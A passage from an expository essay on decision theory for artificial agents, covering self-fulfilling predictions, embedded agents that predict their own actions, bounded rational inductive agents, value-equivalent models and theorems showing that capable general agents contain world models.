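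| 0.55 | Take umbrella | 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.55 | Leave umbrella | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

When her credence in rain is 0.55, she leaves the umbrella at home, even though taking it has a higher expected utility. She accepts a greater risk of getting wet to learn something she has no use for. Good's theorem doesn't justify this, because in it evidence has value only through its effect on later choices. Her decision also depends on the scale of her utilities, which makes no difference in ordinary decision theory. If we double them all, the expected utilities differ by 1 instead of 0.5, and she takes the umbrella.

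A simpler way to plan by expecting success is to assume that you have succeeded and infer what you must have done. In an example from an online discussion, someone needs $200 for rent and has $25. If she gambles the $25, she has a 1 in 16 chance of raising the money. She also knows tomorrow's winning lottery numbers, and entering them would certainly raise it. But if she acted at random, she would enter those numbers one time in a million. Suppose she would gamble one time in ten. Her chance of succeeding through the gamble is then 1 in 160, so given that she succeeds, she is 6,250 times as likely to have gambled as to have entered the numbers.

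This method favours acts that were already likely, whether or not they are the best. We can correct for this by supposing that the same act must succeed several times in a row. If we require five successes, the gamble's chance falls to about 1 in 10 million, and the lottery becomes the more likely explanation. The more successes we require, the closer the method comes to picking the act with the highest chance of success.

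### Biasing the motor or the forecast

In both FixDT and active inference, an agent's movements follow from what it expects them to be. An agent has trouble learning good fixed points that repel, so Demski looks for ways to make them attract. He considers whether also borrowing active inference's optimism would solve the problem.

One way is to change how the motor responds to the robot's probability, which determines whether a fixed point attracts or repels. If a designer replaced the robot's curve with its inverse, a probability of 0.53 would make the motor run 52% of the time. The fixed point at 1/2 would attract, and the robot would have trouble learning to turn the motor fully on or off. If the motor copied the robot's probability, every probability would be a fixed point and none would attract. If the motor first shifted the probability toward the better outcome, only the best action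 would be a fixed point, and the robot could learn it.

Demski objects that the motor would have to work out which outcome is better. The more the motor shifts the probability, the more good outcomes the robot can learn to bring about. In the limit, the motor would examine the robot's beliefs and make the best decision itself, which is classical decision theory with the motor as the decision maker.

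The other way is to bias the agent's probabilities. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs can cause or prevent them. The network reports honestly, and when more than one forecast would be accurate, it chooses the one that leads to the fewest runs. But there are about 5% more runs than it predicts, so its reporters keep raising their forecasts. A forecast of 100 leads to 105 runs, and a forecast of 105 leads to about 110. The executives then ask the reporters to publish 10% less than they believe. If viewers react to the published number as before, publishing 90 instead of 100 leads to about 95 runs, and the total begins to fall.

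Demski objects that a number the network has deliberately lowered is no longer calibrated, so it is unclear why one should still call it a probability. Demski also objects that viewers may notice the bias and correct for it. If they read 90 as 100, there will be 105 runs again. Whether biasing the forecast works therefore depends on how the agent's beliefs affect the world. A motor might respond to whatever number the robot sends it, but people can ask how a forecaster arrived at her number.

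### An agent that predicts its own actions

In FixDT, the agent's prediction causes its action. An agent can also choose its actions by planning and still predict them. The best-known version of this idea begins with AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000.

At each step, AIXI outputs an action and receives a percept, which includes a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Its prior favours simple environments, so one whose shortest program is n bits long has a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. AIXI raises the weight of environments that predict its percepts well, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it is a standard for what a learning agent could achieve.

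AIXI's environments treat its actions as inputs, like button presses in a video game. An environment gives a probability for each percept that might follow an action, but none for the action itself. AIXI resembles Alexei, a video game player described in *Embedded Agency*, who can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom because he isn't part of the game.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, replace environments with *universes*, which contain the agent as well as everything around it. Hutter is one of the authors. A universe gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its percepts, and this changes how the agent learns:

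- AIXI: new weight of an environment ∝ old weight × P(percept | history, action)
- Embedded agent: new weight of a universe ∝ old weight × P(action | history) × P(percept | history, action)

Because of the extra factor, the agent's own action is evidence about which universe it is in. Suppose it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
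| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

The agent considers two universes equally likely. In the first, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the second, with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the probability that it is in the first universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the other player cooperates is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, that probability is 0.18.

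- Cooperating is worth 0.82 × 3 = 2.46.
- Defecting is worth 0.18 × 4 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.54.

The agent therefore cooperates, as evidential decision theory recommends. An agent that treated the other player's choice as independent of its own would assign the same probability q to the other player cooperating, whichever act it chose itself. Cooperating would be worth 3q and defecting 3q + 1, so it would defect.

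The embedded agent reasons evidentially without its designers telling it to, because it learns about itself and the world from the same hypotheses. Unlike Slepnev's agent, it doesn't need to read the other player's code. Meulemans and colleagues point out that similar agents are common, since agents may have the same origin, like organisms that share genes, or may have found similar solutions to the same task.

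In this example, though, the correlation between the players' choices disappears as the agent learns which universe they are in, because the choices are independent once the universe is known. When the agent is 99.9% sure that it is in the friendlier universe, the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.900 if the agent cooperates and 0.893 if it defects, so defecting is better. This is much like the tickle defence, in which an agent who knows herself well learns nothing more from her choice. Exact copies are different, because learning more about the universe only confirms that both players run the same program.

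### What the theorems establish

The main results of Meulemans and colleagues depend on a *grain of truth*, which means the agent gives some weight to the true universe among its hypotheses. Under this condition, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the future doesn't resemble the past. This matters when several agents learn at once, because each one's behaviour changes as the others learn.

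Embedded agents with a grain of truth provably converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is close to the best one according to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. The guarantee doesn't cover the stronger *embedded equilibrium*, in which the agents respond to the similarities that really exist. Under the weaker one, an agent might stop cooperating because it wrongly expects the others to defect if it cooperates, and then never learn that it was wrong.

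A grain of truth is hard to guarantee. AIXI considers only computable environments, and no computer program can run AIXI, so it can't consider a universe that contains another AIXI agent, and two such agents couldn't have accurate hypotheses about each other. Meulemans and his co-authors solve this with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?", even about programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program asks this question about itself and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle can give each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2 and neither answer is wrong. This is a fixed point, much like the one FixDT finds for the statement that is true only when its probability is low. With the oracle, the agents can consider every computable universe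 as well as universes that contain agents like themselves.

Another theorem gives a reason for an agent to expect others to resemble it. Under a prior that favours short programs, the agent's policy is always somewhat correlated with its environment, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, two copies take hardly more, while two unrelated policies of that length take about 2,000.

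But the correlation may be very small. There are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strangers whose policies take 1,000 bits to specify. If it takes 10 bits to specify that the second player is a copy, the combined weight of these strangers could be about a thousand times the weight of the copy. With the payoffs above, cooperating is better only if it raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than 1/3. A preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee an increase that large, so the agent would have to learn from experience that the other player resembles it.

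The agent still needs a goal that is separate from its predictions. It predicts what it will do, but it acts on the plan with the highest expected reward. The self-prediction affects that plan by changing what the agent expects other players to do. Without that effect, Levi would call it a useless epiphenomenon.

### Are planning and prediction the same kind of work?

Yudkowsky rejects the idea behind active inference in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, a LessWrong post from 7 December 2025. He describes a trick he occasionally uses to get up in the morning. He imagines himself getting out of bed in a few moments, puts this image where his mind stores its next movement, and lets it happen. The image feels like a prediction, but he isn't trying to convince himself that he will get up. He thinks it is wrong to believe something because the belief would be useful.

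In his view, the image is a plan. It draws partly on past experience, as a prediction does, but its purpose is to control his movements. He accepts that the brain sometimes reuses predictive machinery for planning, but considers this an accident of evolution with no deep significance for planning itself. As a counterexample, he cites Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which kept prediction and planning apart and "worked just fine". In the comments, he compared equations that add the two to a town sign that adds up the town's elevation, population and founding year.

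Deep Blue is good evidence that a system can keep decisions and predictions separate, at least when it chooses from a short list of legal moves. A reader accepted this for agents with few options and few hypotheses, but not for someone deciding what to write in a blog post. There are too many possible posts to compare, so the writer has to decide on the parts separately. Whether she should write for readers like Alice or readers like Bob may depend on whether the post will include a certain idea, so while she considers the audience, she has to predict what she will decide about the idea. When she turns to deciding whether to include the idea, she has to predict which audience she will choose.

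Another reader agreed, and gave the example of a programmer who could build an ambitious or a modest version of a project. She should redesign the basic data structures now if she will build the ambitious version, but patch what she has if she will build the modest one. So her first step depends on predicting her eventual choice, but what she learns along the way also affects that choice. This reader thought any intelligent agent would plausibly face the problem, because agents find their own decisions harder to predict as they become more intelligent.

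This is a convincing case that planners need to predict their own choices, but it doesn't show that predicting a choice is the same as making it. If the writer is predicting whether she will include the idea, her habits are relevant evidence, but if she is deciding whether to include it, she should ask whether it would improve the post. Hieronymi drew the same distinction between *whether you will* and *whether to*. Another participant suggested that "believing in" a bakery you are helping to create is closer to deciding to invest in it than to predicting an outside event.

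Prediction and decision are hardest to separate in programs that read each other's code. Suppose a program cooperates if and only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate. Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other, because a proof that they cooperate would make them do so, and by Löb's theorem this is enough for the proof to exist. By the same reasoning, two copies of a program that defects if and only if it can prove that its partner will defect will both defect. Each pair fulfils its own prediction, and Löb's theorem works equally well for both, so whoever writes the programs has to decide which prediction is worth fulfilling.

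## Can an agent choose well by estimating only the value of its options?

An agent that only estimates the value of its options may never discover that it has undervalued one it doesn't take. A theory built on such estimates therefore needs a rule for when the agent must try options it would otherwise pass over.

### Promises and tests

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a theory of agents that choose by estimating only the value of their options. In each of a series of decision problems, the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one, and estimates the reward it will get, which is always between 0 and 1. It tries to maximise only the current round's reward. It takes advice from *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for it. A hypothesis may contain a detailed model of the weather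 or just a fixed rule, but the agent judges it only by whether the options it recommends yield the rewards it promised.

The theory has two conditions:

- *No overestimation*: in the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of (reward − promise) over the tests, must then fall without limit across the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

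An agent that meets both conditions is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA. Neither condition is very useful alone. An agent could avoid overestimation by always estimating 0, and it could satisfy coverage by always estimating 1, because no hypothesis could have a higher estimate.

Suppose that in round t one option pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, and the other pays a known amount x. Under Bayesian theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which soon takes far too long. A BRIA doesn't need to calculate it. One hypothesis recommends x and promises x. It always keeps its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If nobody can guess these digits better than chance, this hypothesis earns 0.5 on average when tested, so the estimate must also eventually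 be at least 0.49. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5. In the limit, the agent must therefore estimate at least the larger of x and 0.5, and must earn that much. It can only do this by taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and x when it is above, apart from a vanishing share of rounds.

### An auction among hypotheses

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that runs an auction among hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. In one version, the i-th hypothesis on the list gets 1/(n × i²) at the end of round n.

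In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. The first hypothesis recommends the $5 and promises 0.5, and the second recommends the $10 and promises 1. Both start with nothing, and the first wins the opening tie.

| Round | Bid for the $5 | Bid for the $10 | The agent takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | $5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.458 | $5 |
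| 5 | 0.5 | 0.521 | $10 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | $10 |

In round 5 the second hypothesis pays 0.521 and receives 1, so it can afford to bid its full promise from then on. In the market described earlier, a rich trader could keep the estimated value of the $10 low with bets that were never settled. Here a hypothesis can't bet against an option, so a pessimistic hypothesis can't stop an optimistic one from saving enough to get its option tested.

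An overconfident hypothesis that promises 1 for the $5 loses money whenever it wins with a bid above 0.5, and it needs more allowance before it can overbid again. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. With the formula above, that allowance is about 12.3 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round, however many hypotheses there are.

These guarantees hold only in the limit, and a BRIA may need a very large number of rounds to get close to it. If the hypothesis recommending the $10 had been 1,000th on the list, and no other hypothesis had recommended the $10, it would have needed about e^500,000 rounds to accumulate 0.5. The tests are also real choices, so a BRIA can make irreversible mistakes, just as an agent that explores at random can.

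A BRIA needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, it could always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then never test that hypothesis, which would violate coverage.

### What would the other option have paid?

Most theories of learning assume that each option has a definite reward, whether or not the agent takes it. Oesterheld and colleagues define a reward only for the option the agent takes. One reason is a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent knows both rewards and takes the better option. If the second option's reward is 1, the agent takes it, so its reward is 0. If its reward is 0, the agent takes the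 first option, so the second option's reward is 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no agent can know both rewards and take the better option. A BRIA learns to take the first option almost every time, because a hypothesis that estimates its reward at 0.5 is always correct, and the second option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it.

Researchers often judge a learning agent by its *regret*, which is how much more it could have earned from the best option. Oesterheld and his co-authors give a version of Newcomb's problem in which this standard leads to bad results. If the agent takes one box with probability p, taking one box pays 1/4 + p/2, and taking both pays p/4 more.

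| p | One box pays | Both boxes pay | Expected reward | Expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that minimises regret always takes both boxes and earns the least. BRIAs learn to take one box, and their choices generally agree with evidential decision theory. A causal theorist will say that the third column is what matters, because someone who takes one box passes up another 0.25. The theory of BRIAs doesn't refute this complaint, and it has no term for the amount passed up.

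### One estimate, or a price for every sentence

BRIAs were partly inspired by logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues devised as a market in mathematical statements. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price serves as the sentence's probability. Over time, a separate process reveals more true sentences. The market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor's prices become coherent in the limit, and it learns to give provable sentences a probability close to 1, often long before anyone has proved them.

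| | Logical inductor | BRIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | A probability for every sentence | One choice and one estimate per round |
| Competitors | Traders in sentences | Hypotheses that promise rewards |
| How they fail | They lose money when the truth comes out | Rewards fall short of their promises |
| Options not taken | Conditional estimates that nothing may test | No estimate |

A BRIA doesn't need to estimate how likely it is to take the $10, or what would follow if it did something else. It doesn't even have to estimate its own reward accurately, since it may underestimate it forever. But a BRIA that has learned when to carry an umbrella has no probability of rain to use in deciding whether to water the garden. Any such forecast is inside a hypothesis, and the agent receives only a recommended action and an estimated reward. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether stronger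 conditions could give BRIAs the coherence of logical inductors.

### Lotteries and games

BRIAs don't start from probabilities, but they learn to treat lotteries much as expected utility theory recommends. If one option in each round is a lottery ticket, and a hypothesis can efficiently identify it and calculate its average payoff, a BRIA's average reward will be at least the average value of the tickets. The same holds for payoffs that are fixed but look random to the agent, like distant digits of π, as long as the agent has no efficient way to pick out rounds in which they are unusually high or low. The theory takes rewards as given, so it explains how an agent can learn expected values but not where its utilities come from.

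When two BRIAs play each other, each gets on average at least its *maximin* payoff, the most it can guarantee with a single fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, defecting guarantees 1, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. The *folk theorem* of Oesterheld and colleagues shows that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoff, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Some pairs therefore learn to cooperate almost every time, even though each agent cares only about the current round.

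The proof arranges the tests so that cooperation survives. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises a reward of 4, the agent tests it only in rounds in which the other player also defects. Each time, the agent earns 1 and the hypothesis's record falls by 3, so the agent may reject it. Defecting against a cooperator would have earned 4, but the theory assigns no reward to outcomes that didn't happen.

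The theorem also allows much less appealing results. If one player always cooperates and the other defects 60% of the time, their average payoffs are 1.2 and 3.6, both above 1. So we can't infer much about how two agents will play from knowing that they are BRIAs.

### When a wrong forecast does no harm

A hypothesis that does model the world may not have to model it accurately. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, a *model* gives the reward for each action and the probability of each next state. The agent uses it to calculate the *value* of a state, which is the total reward it can expect from there on, usually with later rewards discounted. To improve its estimate, it averages over the possible next states:

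new value of s = average of (reward + γ × value of the next state)

Here γ is the discount factor, and the calculation is called a *Bellman update*. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if both models give the same Bellman update for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

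Suppose an action leads to state A with probability 0.9 and state B with probability 0.1, but the agent's model swaps these probabilities. The action brings no immediate reward, and future rewards are not discounted.

| Value of A | Value of B | Correct update | Update from the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The forecast is equally wrong in both rows, but the error does no harm when the states are worth the same. When they are worth 10 and 0, an agent offered a certain 6 instead would take it and get 3 less on average than if it had refused.

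Grimm and his co-authors also prove that the most accurate model available may be the wrong one to use. Suppose the walker gets 10 if she leaves her umbrella and stays dry, and 0 if she gets wet. She can remember only one of two models.

| | Sunny | Cloudy | Rain | Value of leaving the umbrella |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True probabilities | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Model 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9 |
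| Model 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 8 |

Model 2 has a better expected logarithmic score, so the usual method of fitting models to data would select it. But Model 1 gives the right value, because it is wrong only about sun versus cloud, a difference that doesn't matter to her.

Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle helps explain the success of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Their follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), contrasts the principle with the classical way of learning a model.

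Classical methods build a model without regard to how the agent will use it, so the model may represent aspects of the environment that don't matter to the task. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also holds that a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

The more value functions a model must work for, the less inaccurate it can be. With 20 states and 5 actions, a model contains 2,000 transition probabilities. If the model must give correct updates for every action, each additional independent value function lowers the upper bound on the number of dimensions along which these probabilities can vary by 100. After 20 such functions, only the true probabilities meet the requirement. An agent can therefore use a poor model if its task is fixed, but it needs an accurate one if it could be given any task.

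### The world-model theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that may have no explicit model. It examines whether an agent could learn to achieve a wide range of goals without learning how its environment works.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that its transition probabilities don't change. The agent can see which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. A goal can be to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. It can also be a sequence of such sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

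The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then calculate an estimate of every transition probability P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a transition has a probability of 0.9 and the agent is optimal for goals up to depth 19, the error in the estimate of that probability is at most 0.1. If the agent's failure rate is 0.5, the bound rises to about 0.14. For a rare transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound for an optimal agent at the same depth is 0.033, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition.

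To extract the model, we offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Both require it to go to state s and take action a ten times. It achieves one goal if the action leads to state A at most r times, and the other if it does so more than r times. The two goals require different first actions, so we can see immediately which one the agent has chosen.

Suppose the true probability of reaching A is 0.9. The chance of reaching it at most eight times is 0.26, and the chance of reaching it at most nine times is 0.65. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than r" until r reaches 9, and then switches. We can infer from the switch that the median number of successes is 9, so the probability must be close to 0.9. Acting on the reversed model did no harm when both states were worth 5, but here it would lead an agent to choose "at most r" when r is 5. The agent would then succeed 0.16%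 of the time, when it could have succeeded 99.8% of the time.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If a goal requires reaching A at the next step, the agent only has to know which action makes this most likely. With two actions, the same one is best whether their chances of reaching A are 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal short-sighted agent's policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability. Since BRIAs also aim only at the current reward, the theorem gives no reason to think they must contain a world model.

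To test the procedure, Richens and his co-authors built a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on increasingly long records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. These results are encouraging, but the environment was far smaller than any a practical agent would face.

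### Extensions and limits

Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if their failure rate is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin between two incompatible goals achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, and we learn nothing from its choice.

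Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent is deterministic. We can ask the agent to either reach A on one attempt or miss it k times in a row. If the chance of reaching A is 0.1, the probability of missing it 21 times in a row is 0.109, and the probability of missing it 22 times is 0.098. An optimal agent pursues the likelier outcome, so it tries to miss A when k is 21 and to reach A when k is 22. From this switch we can infer that the chance of reaching A is between about 0.099 and 0.103.

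The theorem holds even when the agent can't see which state it is in, but Cifuentes points out that this depends on defining goals by the real states, so the agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. If all states look the same and the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent can act optimally without knowing any transition probabilities.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of test goals. It treats each test as a bet between two actions and calculates how often the agent can choose the wrong one and still do that well. If the actions succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an agent that falls 5% short of the best possible result chooses wrongly about 5.6% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, an agent with the same shortfall chooses wrongly 27.5% of the time. Good performance therefore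 requires only the distinctions that matter to the tests, and no theorem of this kind can show that the agent must distinguish states that the tests never separate.

Nayebi also proves that perfect transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had chosen differently. Suppose the walker has two routes home, and each gets her wet on half of all days. Both routes might be wet on the same days, or exactly one might be wet each day. Her transition probabilities are the same in both cases. But if she took the river path and got wet, the other route would also have been wet in the first case and dry in the second. So even an agent that contains an accurate world model may be unable to tell what would have happened if it had taken the other option.

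A more serious objection concerns how competent any agent can be. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal, without randomness or memory. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on some deep enough goal. Small shortfalls can compound, so that an agent 1% less likely than the best agent to complete each sub-goal will complete a series of 69 only half as often. Richens and his co-authors say that an agent must have an extremely accurate model if it can keep its failure rate within any fixed limit below 1 on deep enough goals. Among the agents that Lu and colleagues consider, only an optimal one can stay within such a limit at every depth.

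Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. Where the agent does well, their error bound is tighter, for example 0.025 instead of 0.1 when P = 0.9, the depth is 19 and the agent never fails. For other transitions, the agent's behaviour doesn't determine an accurate model. Their published algorithm also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent knows about an environment whose probabilities are already known, but can't be used as it stands to learn about an unfamiliar one.

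### Is a recoverable forecast a basic one?

Richens and colleagues describe learning a sufficiently capable policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate world model. They point out that planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a model and a policy, and their own method recovers a model from a policy and its goals. If each can be worked out from the other two, the theorem is no reason to call the model basic and the policy derived.

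The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model. An agent could look up its actions in a huge table that lists the best action for every goal and history. We could calculate the transition probabilities from the table's entries, but the agent would never calculate or consult a probability. Richens and his co-authors accept that they have proved only that the model exists in the policy, and make no claim about what the agent knows.

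A better argument that real agents would use a model relies on limited storage rather than on the theorem. In the experimental environment, 2,000 numbers describe all the transitions, but the number of possible goals grows so quickly with depth that no agent could store a separate answer for each. An agent that handles unfamiliar goals needs a compact way to work out what to do, and a model of its environment is an obvious candidate. This supports prediction as part of the mechanism in agents with many goals, but not in an agent with one simple task.

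The theorem does improve on Savage's in one respect. A walker who is certain of rain under a clear sky can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but she can't be good at achieving a wide range of goals that depend on the weather. Someone who sees forecasts as tools can welcome this result, because accuracy follows from being able to achieve many possible goals. It doesn't help someone who thinks a false forecast is irrational even when it could never lead to a worse outcome.

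But the theorem doesn't derive accuracy from value alone either, because it assumes that the agent succeeds nearly as often as any agent could in the real environment, and that standard depends on the true probabilities. Richens and colleagues also consider a version in which the agent only has to do well according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is true, so the walker who is certain of rain passes this test too.
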